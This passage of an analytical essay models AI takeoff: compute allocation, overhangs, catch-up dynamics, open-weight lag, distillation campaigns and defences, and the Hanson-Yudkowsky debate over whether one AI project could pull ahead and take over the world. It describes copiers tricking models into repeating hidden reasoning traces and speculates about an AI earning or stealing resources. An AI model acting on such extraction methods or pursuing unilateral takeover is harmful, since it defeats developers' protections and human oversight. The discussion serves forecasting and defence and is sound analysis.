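The companies that relied most on investors spent the largest share on research, as the borrowing extension predicts. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a young company may rely on investors because it has few customers. The figures also aren't enough to determine a and b, the importance of software and hardware. For example, a company should put 75 percent of its own effort into software if software and hardware matter equally and investors supply a third of its resources, but also if it has no investors and software matters three times as much as hardware.

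Anthropic's figures for 2026 don't fit the pattern. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan calculates from the company's accounts that uses other than serving paying customers made up at least 62 percent of its computing costs in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. These uses include free users and internal use as well as research. Yet Anthropic had become less dependent on investors, with half-year revenue of $16.3 billion against computing and infrastructure costs of $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

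A shortage of chips may explain this. Anthropic says that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available. Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy and values research above the revenue it gives up. The company was not short of money. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. If an AI project cannot quickly turn extra revenue into more chips, paid work is worth less to it than the model assumes.

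### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that money cannot buy software, but companies already buy it indirectly by paying researchers. In Epoch AI's figures, staff accounted for 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 23 percent of Z.ai's. If an AI could earn the money to buy software with a quarter of the effort needed to write it, then in the simple version of the model it would stop improving itself and spend all its time earning. Its growth rate would double from 0.5 to 1, so its takeoff would be faster, but it would depend entirely on other people's work. The limit on useful borrowing would also disappear. Software costs little to copy, so a seller could charge far less than a buyer would spend writing it, although a leading project may prefer not to sell.

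Hoffman takes the price of hardware as given, which suits a project too small to affect it, but the largest laboratories are no longer that small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's computing costs grew fourfold in the year to mid-2026. If a laboratory started with an eighth of the world's capacity and quadrupled its own every year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need the entire total in just under five years.

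If a project outgrows its suppliers and the price of hardware rises in proportion to the hardware the AI already has, the AI puts two thirds of its effort into software, instead of half as in the simple model, and its intelligence grows as the cube of time instead of exponentially. Large orders could also make hardware cheaper, because manufacturers learn from experience. If each doubling of the AI's hardware cuts the price by 13 percent, growth becomes divergent instead of exponential and software's share of effort falls to 44 percent. Scarcity is likely to matter more in the short run, when factories cannot expand, and learning more in the long run.

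The formula also lets the AI make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Economists can replace it with two extreme alternatives. In one, hardware and software are perfect substitutes and intelligence is their average. In the other, they are useful only together and intelligence equals whichever is smaller. All three versions grow at a rate of 0.5 when the price is 1, but they respond very differently when it rises to 4 or when trade stops:

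| How the inputs combine | Growth rate at p = 4 | Effort spent on software at p = 4 | Growth without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of H and S | 0.5 | 100% | Exponential, at 0.5 |
| √(HS) | 0.25 | 50% | Linear |
| Smaller of H and S | 0.2 | 20% | None |

If self-improvement is a good substitute for bought hardware, expensive hardware leads the AI to put more effort into self-improvement and hardly slows its progress. If the AI needs both in fixed proportions, expensive hardware makes it spend more of its time earning money, and an AI cut off from suppliers stops improving immediately. The evidence on which case is more realistic concerns inputs that a project cannot make for itself.

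Software may also improve less than proportionally to the effort spent on it. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double the speed of research. If Hoffman's AI faced the same diminishing returns on software, then with any fixed split of its effort, its intelligence would grow as the fourth power of time instead of exponentially.

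Finally, the AI in the model receives its hardware the moment it pays. A delivery delay of 1 unit of time lowers the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.41, and a delay of 4 lowers it to 0.28. An AI ten times as productive at both tasks would grow ten times as fast with instant delivery, but only about three times as fast with a delay of 4.

Delay matters even more if a + b is above 1. If hardware takes a year to arrive, earlier orders determine how much hardware the AI will have throughout the coming year, and its growing intelligence can improve only its software. Capability can diverge within that year only if software improvement alone is enough, which requires b to be above 1. If a and b are both 0.8, capability would diverge with instant delivery but not with any fixed delay, however short.

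Borrowing does little to shorten the wait. Epoch AI doubts that financing is the immediate limit on growth, because it finds that investors are willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term payment commitments if suppliers such as Google and Broadcom cover part of the risk. Renting existing chips is quicker than ordering new ones. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, reports in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, with capacity building up over May and June. But even two months is too long for a takeoff that lasts days, so the AI would have to rely mainly on the hardware it already had.

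## One-time gains from what others have already made

Even an AI that cannot wait for new chips or new research can use what already exists. Published books, known methods, idle computers and a rival's current model make up a *stock* of outside improvements, and a project gains from each only once. New papers, new chips and the rival's next model make up a *flow*, which can keep raising capability as long as others keep producing. Many sources supply both. For example, an AI might read a century of a journal's back issues in an hour, but then have to wait three months for the next issue.

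Improvements that others have already made matter for takeoff because a system may absorb them far faster than anyone produced them. The resulting jump can be large and sudden, but it ends once the system has absorbed what is available.

### Bostrom's overhang

Bostrom thought two such stocks might be available to the first human-level AI. One is content. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises the argument, a machine that understood text as well as a person but read much faster could read the whole internet and become much more capable. The other is hardware, because a project with a working design might scale it up by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers. Writers on takeoff call an unused stock like this an *overhang*. In Bostrom's equation, an overhang makes recalcitrance temporarily very low, so even modest effort brings fast improvement.

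Grace replied in the comments that developers would use up such easy gains on the way to human level. She doubted that anyone would have a machine that reads at superhuman speed but had not read most of the internet while learning to read. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers would already be using a lot of it. She added that both overhangs are "one-off events", so even an unused one would not sustain growth.

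She has largely been right about text. Developers trained language models on much of the public web years before those models could do a skilled person's work. The largest laboratories have used up much of the hardware overhang too. By the end of 2025, OpenAI already had so much of the world's AI computing power that ten times as much would have equaled or exceeded the world's total. A small project with a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power could still grow a thousandfold if it could raise the money.

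One commenter suggested that an AI might have to pass a threshold before it could use some stocks. For example, a library would go unused until an AI could read. The commenter acknowledged that the overhang would not explain why the ability to read appeared suddenly. It seems more plausible that the usable stock would grow with the AI's ability, without a sharp threshold. A model may have trained on every published paper about chip design and still be unable to design a chip, but better reasoning would let it get more out of what it has read.

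The commenter also considered whether a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers lacked. Those resources might transform a project run by nine people in a basement, but would add much less to one that already had government backing.

An AI that uses a stock of existing knowledge or hardware early still keeps the benefit. Another commenter argued that an AI that has read everything and runs on vast hardware, but still reasons poorly, will be well beyond any person by the time its reasoning reaches human quality. Part of the rise then happens before anyone would call the system human-level, so the measured takeoff is shorter.

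### A model of catching up

The simplest model of a project that only copies makes its speed proportional to how far behind it is:

dI/dt = k(F − I)

Here I is the follower's capability, F is the frontier, the best capability any project has reached, and k measures how quickly the follower closes the gap. Suppose the frontier stays at 10, the follower starts at 1, and k is 1 per month. The follower reaches 6.7 after one month and 9.6 after three, then levels off near 10.

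This follower's capability grows almost tenfold in three months, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes about 4 days, the second 9 and the third 33, and there is never a fourth. Someone who watched only this follower could easily mistake its progress for a takeoff, but in an intelligence explosion the doublings would get shorter.

That test can fail if the follower has to learn in stages. Suppose it can use only material up to 1.5 times its own level, just as a student needs algebra before calculus. It then grows exponentially, doubling every 1.4 months, until it reaches 6.7 after 3.8 months. Until then, its curve looks just like exponential self-improvement, and an observer could tell the two apart only by looking at the frontier.

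Copying alone cannot move the frontier, because the follower's speed falls to zero when I equals F. If its own work adds growth at rate r while the frontier grows at rate g, the follower eventually overtakes the leader only if r is greater than g. A project that copies several leaders could become a better all-rounder than any of them, for example by taking programming from one and mathematics from another, but it would not exceed the best existing level in either skill.

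A growing frontier turns the stock into a flow. The follower settles at the level where it grows as fast as the frontier, so k(F − I) = gI, which gives it a share k/(k + g) of the frontier's capability. Its lag in time is ln(1 + g/k)/g. With k still at 1 per month:

| Growth rate of the frontier per month (g) | Follower's share of frontier capability | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.98 months |
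| 0.5 | 67% | 0.81 months |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 months |
| 5 | 17% | 0.36 months |

As the frontier speeds up, the follower falls further behind in capability, even though its lag in months shrinks. In every row, the follower eventually grows at the frontier's rate. A project that only copied would therefore also go through a takeoff, slightly later than the leader and at a lower level of capability.

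A one-time gain can matter much more to a project that improves itself. In the earlier example of a self-sufficient project whose speed is the square of its capability, a project starting at 0.1 diverges at time 10. If it first absorbed a library that raised its capability 6.7-fold, it would diverge at time 1.5. The library would add nothing after the first jump, but all later growth would start from a higher level.

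### How far open-weight models trail

Much of the public evidence on catching up concerns *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most capable models are closed, and customers can use them only through their developers' services. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the model had not changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

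Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 measurement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability.

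The lag also depends on the skill. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking. On short tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps, it only matched a model almost seven months older, although AISI considers this comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, reports a lag of that length for the newer GLM-5.3.

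These figures understate the distance to the true frontier because they leave out models that the leading laboratories have built but not released. They also partly reflect open-weight developers' own research, without which those developers would presumably be further behind. But any other project can acquire the accumulated progress in an open-weight model as quickly as it can download it, so a newcomer can start a few months behind the public frontier without training anything.

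Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides numbers that fit the catch-up model. It uses data from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by the longest tasks they complete about half the time, measured by how long those tasks would take a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long at any given time. If task length stands for capability and open models improved only by copying, k would be about 0.17 per month. If the frontier then started doubling every month, open models would end up only 2.3 months behind but with a fifth of the frontier's capability.

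Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That may not happen, because in the catch-up model a follower can outpace the leader while far behind and then slow to the leader's pace. In an earlier case, according to SemiAnalysis, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, but OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, that same month.

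### What distillation transfers

Followers can copy a closed model through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Followers can therefore keep gaining from a rival's research by distilling each new model it releases.

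Anthropic argues that outsiders mistake the resulting progress for innovation by the copiers. It has a commercial interest in this view, but the NSA, CISA and FBI go further. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory has at least one detail wrong, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both came out after that period.

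The advisory's account of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, suggests that copying a model does not fully reproduce its capabilities. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which was available by early June 2026 according to Raschka's dates. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July. At release, K3 only matched the level closed models had reached 95 days earlier. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, K3 was therefore less capable than Fable 5, which was about seven weeks old by then.

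Experiments show that some abilities transfer much better than others. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested a method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them. Students of a teacher that was good at combining facts answered 79 percent of questions that required combinations absent from their training, compared with 0.7 percent for students of a control teacher without that skill. When the teacher instead knew extra facts, its students recalled only 13 percent of those that the training had left out. Facts are often available elsewhere, so the skill is probably more valuable to a rival. However, this method typically uses the teacher's probabilities for each word, and a rival with ordinary customer access usually sees only text.

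A distilled copy can even get worse at things its teacher was not trained to do. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on writing logical constraints in a formal notation. The largest scored 50.8 percent, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 69.9 percent. DeepSeek had reported 94.3 percent for the same distilled model on a test of mathematics, where the teacher was strong. The paper concludes that plain distillation tends to produce rote imitation.

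The student's ability also depends on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief warns that copiers may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures.

Distillation leaves out most of what a laboratory needs to build the next model. A copier can learn from a model's answers what the model can do, but little about the training methods and failed experiments behind it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also raises the possibility that closed laboratories will keep an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a copier cannot see.

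This limit would weaken if the copied skill were AI research. The follower's own rate of improvement, r in the model, would then rise, and the follower could keep improving after it ran out of things to copy. It may not need to copy the skill if it can use another company's AI directly. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its software development.

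### Measures against distillation

The leading laboratories have concentrated on hiding their models' *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. Traces are especially useful for training. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found student models trained on exact traces did better at programming and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

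Hiding the traces is hard because a copier can try to trick the model into repeating them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a group that did this without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI now scans its models' instructions to other software for leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, it also removes the reasoning that followed. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

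A copier with less data does not necessarily copy proportionally less. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem effective at first fail once the copier trains its model further by trial and error.

In the catch-up model, if open-weight developers only copied and the defences cut k by 90 percent from 0.17, their lag would eventually grow from 4.4 months to about 17. If most of the developers' progress comes from their own research, or if copiers find ways around the defences, the lag should hardly change. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot could have collected its training data before the defences took effect. Later releases will be more informative, although a tighter chip supply could also make the lag grow.

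## Whether one AI's improvements can be used by another

Distillation gives a project some of the capabilities of a rival's AI. The project might also want the improvements behind them, such as a training method, a piece of code or an organised body of knowledge. How far a leading project can get ahead depends partly on whether such improvements work in other AIs.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008 on a blog they shared. They republished the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast local takeoff. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

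Hanson told Yudkowsky he thought the key question was why, in a society with several AIs, an innovation discovered by one wouldn't soon spread to the others.

### A toolmaker that sells nothing

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to spend millions improving them in private. Apart from a few minor patents, it will sell nothing until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

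The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had been able to visit the future and look at modern software. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

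Hanson thinks minds are like this too. By intelligence he means ability averaged over many mental tasks. Most of these tasks draw on many specialised mental modules, so there is no single module to improve in order to raise intelligence. When he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he objected that a system able to innovate across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, far more than a project the size of the first nuclear weapons projects could improve. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square.

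Hanson also argues that teams usually sell access to their improvements, which pays for their next projects and lets other people build on the results. A project that keeps its improvements to itself gives up that income. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this is true outside the project as well as inside it. Hanson therefore couldn't see how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together.

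A project with a thousandth of the world's capability must double ten times to match the world. Doing so in five weeks means doubling every three and a half days. The world economy takes about 15 years to double, so the project would have to grow roughly 1,600 times as fast. Feedback that everyone shares cannot produce such a difference in growth rates, however strong it is.

Hanson also argued that being first has brought a smaller advantage with each major transition in human history. All living people descend from a few thousand early humans. When farming spread, invading farmers contributed only 20 to 50 percent of the later population in the places he cites, because the locals learned to farm too. Hanson estimates that starting the Industrial Revolution raised Western Europeans' share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. He attributes the trend partly to better ways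 of sharing information. But three transitions are a small sample, and descendants are a poor measure for AI, which can copy itself in minutes if it can pay for the computers. Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in wealth than in descendants.

### Why Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they were made

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have outpaced the rest of the world, but he argued that this was because Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the work untouched. A word processor helps people type up their ideas but does little to help them have new ones, so the feedback was weak, as with faster searches at Google. Engelbart's team also depended on everyone else's progress. If a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, improving its own work by 50 percent speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent. An AI that took over more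 and more of the research would escape this limit.

Yudkowsky described the difference using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the reaction sustains itself only if *k* is at least 1. In research, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Suppose *k* is 1.2 for the world as a whole, but only a quarter of the further improvements arise in the project that made the original one, so *k* inside the project is 0.3. Without outside improvements, each new improvement in the project leads to a total of about 1.4, counting itself, before the chain dies out, while the world's improvements go on multiplying. A takeoff could therefore be under way in the world even if no single project could sustain one alone.

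For a local takeoff, a project has to do enough of the improvement process itself to raise its own k above 1. Yudkowsky suggested that a sudden gain in hardware might be enough for an AI that was already improving itself slowly, much as adding uranium can start a chain reaction in a pile that was too small.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons why one AI's improvements would not spread to others. One concerned Hanson's picture of many specialised AIs trading skills. Yudkowsky thought humanlike performance in a single field depends on a whole mind, so an AI that could do biology research would be able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only biology to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

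Knowledge would also be hard to trade. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same code. Trading is harder if their designs differ. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2008 a programmer could obtain a database of chess games but could not buy ready-made knowledge for a new AI. It was easier to let each program learn from the raw examples, and cheaper computing would make relearning easier still.

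Yudkowsky expected the same problem with changes to an AI's code. An AI can modify its own program more easily than it can adapt the modification to a program with a different design. A general insight, such as a better algorithm for a task that many AIs perform, could transfer, and he thought the major ones might be well worth selling. But the buyer would need to understand the algorithm well enough to rebuild it in its own design, which requires the ability to do AI theory. Yudkowsky expected the fastest part of a takeoff to begin as soon as one AI had that ability, so one AI would already be pulling ahead by the time AIs could trade improvements.

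This argument depends on the takeoff being fast, because even a barrier that delays copying by a few days could then be decisive. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, software copies of human researchers run a thousand times as fast as people, so a lead of one day is worth about 2.7 years of research. He thought a self-improving AI would probably either stall or improve extremely fast, because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would keep it improving at a pace people could follow. A compiler that makes programs run faster can be applied to itself, but it gains speed only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, rewrote some of its own rules and then ran out of useful changes.

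### Standards, cities and insights

Hanson replied in a post, "Shared AI Wins", that the variety of AI designs in 2008 was a sign of an immature technology. Inventors of a new technology try many configurations, such as steam-powered cars, and most disappear once people find out what works. Standards also attract users because it is useful to have what everyone else has. Companies that sell software try much harder to make it compatible than academics do, since academics can publish papers about incompatible systems. When many developers follow the same standards, each can use the others' improvements, and a developer working alone needs an enormous advantage to keep up.

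This reflected a disagreement about what a mind consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small features that people can add or replace separately. He compared minds to cities. Someone could design a city with better roads and subways than New York's and build it elsewhere, but few people would move there, because most of what makes New York valuable is its content. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

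Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, whose parts have to work together. Humans and chimpanzees have much the same brain areas but very different abilities. He compared this to dialing 90 percent of a phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. He also argued that a good enough method can speed up gathering content, as the scientific method did.

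Hanson concluded that the central question in the dispute was how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly a project could find a series of them. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times. He thought even this would be far too little to take over the world, which would require an AI about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, or 33 doublings. In 2014 he added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture perform hugely better than another. But those nine years ended in the mid-1990s, well before the methods behind today's AI were shown to work well.

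Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on which conditions would favour a large lead, but disagreed about how far those conditions would hold for AI. Hanson said that leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices spreads them out. Yudkowsky agreed and added two factors that he thought mattered a great deal: how differently the competitors are built, and how quickly their output becomes an input to further work.

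### Two projects that share

A small model separates the effect of sharing on speed from its effect on the lead. Let x be the leader's capability and y the follower's:

dx/dt = ax + sy

dy/dt = ay + sx

Here a measures how fast each project improves through its own work, and s measures the *spillover*, or how much each gains from the other's work. The leader starts at level 1 and the follower at 0.5. The table shows each project's level at time 1 and how much longer the follower needs to reach the leader's time-1 level.

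| | Leader | Follower | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (a = 1, s = 0) | 2.72 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Sharing added to own work (a = 1, s = 0.5) | 3.77 | 2.95 | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| Sharing in place of own work (a = 0.5, s = 0.5) | 2.29 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.22 |

Spillover shrinks the lead in both cases, but it speeds up the leader only when it adds to the projects' own work. That might happen if the projects published research they would have done anyway. In the last row, each project does half as much of its own research and relies on the other for the rest, perhaps because its staff spend their time adapting the other's methods. The leader loses from this because it gives up half its own growth for help from a smaller project. The two projects' combined capability is 4.08, the same as without sharing, so sharing has only moved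 some capability from the leader to the follower.

The ratio is the same in the last two rows because it depends on s and not on a. The sum of the two capabilities grows at the rate a + s and the gap between them at the rate a − s, so the gap shrinks relative to the sum at the rate 2s. If both projects doubled the speed of their own work, the takeoff would be faster but the leader would be no further ahead in relative terms. This fits Hanson's picture of a collective takeoff. The gap can still widen in absolute terms, as it does from 0.5 to 0.82 in the middle row.

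Spillover can go in only one direction. If a = 1 and only the leader's improvements leak, with s = 0.5, both projects reach 2.72 at time 1. The follower then overtakes the leader, because it has the leader's improvements as well as its own. The model exaggerates the follower's gain by assuming that the projects never make the same discovery. A project gains nothing from a rival's improvement that it has already found.

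### When sharing doesn't close the gap

In another post, "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that people can treat any major new technology as a war that one side must win. If enough of them do, they stop sharing and the war becomes real. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on how steeply the technology progresses. If progress is smooth enough, nobody comes to dominate even if nobody shares. If it is steeper, one project dominates unless projects share, and only in this case can expecting a war cause one. If it contains cliffs, one project can pull away even after everyone has tried to share. He thought molecular nanotechnology was probably the steeper kind, and that AI had cliffs.

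The two-project model has no cliffs, because any amount of sharing eventually brings the ratio down to 1. The result changes if the speed at which each project improves by itself is proportional to the square of its capability:

dx/dt = x² + sy²

dy/dt = y² + sx²

Without sharing, the leader's capability diverges at time 1, when the follower's has only reached 1. If a tenth of what each project gains from its own work also reaches the other, the leader pulls further ahead at first, but the ratio of its capability to the follower's levels off at about 8.9, and both capabilities diverge at the same time. If a third or more is shared, the ratio falls towards 1. Even an explosive takeoff may therefore leave the follower fairly close behind if improvements keep reaching it.

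That conclusion assumes that the follower can use the leader's improvements no matter how far behind it is, which Yudkowsky doubted. If the gain from sharing also depends on the receiving project's own capability, the last term in each equation becomes sxy, and the leader pulls away without limit whenever s is below 1. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a weak project can use a strong one's latest work. A weak project may be able to run a program it doesn't understand, but it probably can't use a training method that needs expertise or equipment it lacks.

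A large AI might also pull ahead while selling every improvement it makes. Suppose all projects use the same technology and differ only in computing power. Each project sells its innovations at the same price and spends the income on more computers. The leader can then outgrow the others if doubling its size more than doubles its rate of innovation, as with projects that buy from the same suppliers in Hoffman's model.

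For example, suppose the rate is proportional to the square of a project's size, and take one project of size 1 and a thousand rivals of size 0.5. At first, the leader produces only 0.4 percent as many innovations as its rivals combined. If time is measured so that the leader's size becomes infinite at time 1, the leader is as large as all thousand rivals combined by time 0.999. Every project has the same knowledge throughout, so Hanson's question about why innovations wouldn't spread doesn't apply here.

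An important question is whether one large project innovates more than several small ones with the same total resources. Duplicated research alone could give it an advantage. If ten equal laboratories each spend half their effort on the same work, they produce 5.5 units of distinct results, while a single laboratory with all their resources could produce 10. Yudkowsky expected a much larger advantage for a single mind, because a mind can connect ideas directly instead of passing them on in words. He noted that four chimpanzees can't do what one human can, although a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The history of business gives a reason for doubt, since no company has outgrown the rest of the economy just by being large. It is unclear whether AI projects will scale more like brains or more like companies, and the answer may depend on how well thousands of copies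 of an AI can work together.

### What happened with language models

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Most leading language models are variants of one kind of neural network, the *transformer*, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also use transformers for speech and images, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with others. Yudkowsky had said that improvements wouldn't transfer between projects if the projects kept using incompatible designs, as they did in 2008. Projects later moved to similar designs, so his prediction was never tested as he stated it.

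He also overlooked that improvements could spread through human researchers. He assumed that an AI receiving a general insight would need to understand AI theory. In practice, researchers at the receiving laboratory understood the theory and built the new method into their own models, so improvements spread between AIs that could not have explained them.

This route works at the speed of human researchers, which could be too slow in a takeoff that lasts days. But if AIs do the research at several laboratories, they can also help each laboratory adopt the others' methods faster. AI agents already do much of the work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If those agents become able to do AI theory at about the same time, the leading project will face rivals that can rebuild its improvements almost as soon as they learn of them. Yudkowsky's argument depends on one project reaching this stage well before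 the others.

The knowledge and skills a network has already learned have proved much harder to transfer than methods. A laboratory can't cut the part that writes good code out of a rival's network and insert it into its own. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their *weights*, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, but this works mainly when the models had the same starting point and early training. They have also connected separately trained image networks to language models, which takes some further training. Distillation avoids the need to combine networks but loses some of the original model's ability. So the example of the two AIs and the apple describes trained networks fairly well. But methods matter more for takeoff, because a better method improves every later model that uses it.

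The evidence is mixed on Hanson's claim that intelligence needs thousands of separately improved modules. In 2008 he wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". He saw promise in Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand, but Yudkowsky dismissed it. Developers have since built very capable general systems by training fairly uniform networks on huge amounts of text, which is close to the approach Hanson called fantasy. But people other than the developers wrote most of that text, which supports his view that an AI would need to inherit a large part of what humanity already knew.

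Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against that view. In 2017, this DeepMind program learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected that narrow tools could make such progress. Go is also an unusually easy case, because self-play gives a program all the experience it needs.

Yudkowsky was further off about computing power. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, might be able to run a mind of roughly human ability. Today's leading models need data centres. This makes it harder for a small project to take the world by surprise, but it also means that shared methods do less to narrow the gap between projects, because a project may know exactly how to train a leading model and still be unable to afford it.

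People have disagreed about how to score the debate. One tally from 2023 slightly favoured Hanson overall. It gave him points for predicting that AI projects would share knowledge and methods, and on the importance of computing power. It gave Yudkowsky points on Cyc and for expecting hand-built AI before emulations of human brains. Some readers would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing knowledge, arguing that developers mostly train new models from scratch and reuse little of the old ones. Others replied that transferring parts between networks was already common. One reader suspected that the predictions had never been clear enough to score, since people could still argue about them so long afterwards.

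Much of this disagreement disappears if one scores methods and trained networks separately, since Hanson did better on methods and Yudkowsky on trained networks. The claim that a few deep insights would matter more than many small ones is harder to score. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to many small advances, while some readers of the tally thought most of the improvement came from more computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

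These scores don't show whether one AI would get far ahead of its rivals once it could do AI research by itself, because people did most of the research in the period the scores cover. But AI agents now write their improvements in the same programming languages as human researchers and test them on the same kinds of chips. While that remains true, a rival with enough computing power should be able to use an AI's improvement about as easily as a person's, unless the project that owns the improvement keeps it secret.

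## Whether a leading project would sell its improvements or keep them

One of Hanson's objections to his imaginary toolmaker was that it gave up the income from selling its improvements. But selling them would help its rivals. Whether a leading AI project sells its improvements or keeps them therefore affects how far ahead it gets, even if they would work equally well in every laboratory.

### AI for sale and AI as a private asset

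Ben Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* links each choice to a different economic role for AI. If AI is an ordinary *technology*, projects sell new algorithms as soon as they have them and fund the research with licence fees, so it hardly matters which project made which discovery. If AI is a *project-specific factor of production*, the leading project owns methods and trained systems that nobody else can buy, and it uses them to build more.

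Even then, Hoffman argues, renting, leaks and diminishing returns could keep the leading project's rivals close.

A project with secret algorithms may earn the most by renting out its AI, but a rich rival can then hire that AI to help build a competing one. If the AI can do half of all research work and does it three times as fast as people, the rival's research takes two thirds as long as before. The owner's research speeds up by the same amount, so renting out the AI earns the owner money but leaves it with no speed advantage over that rival from using the AI.

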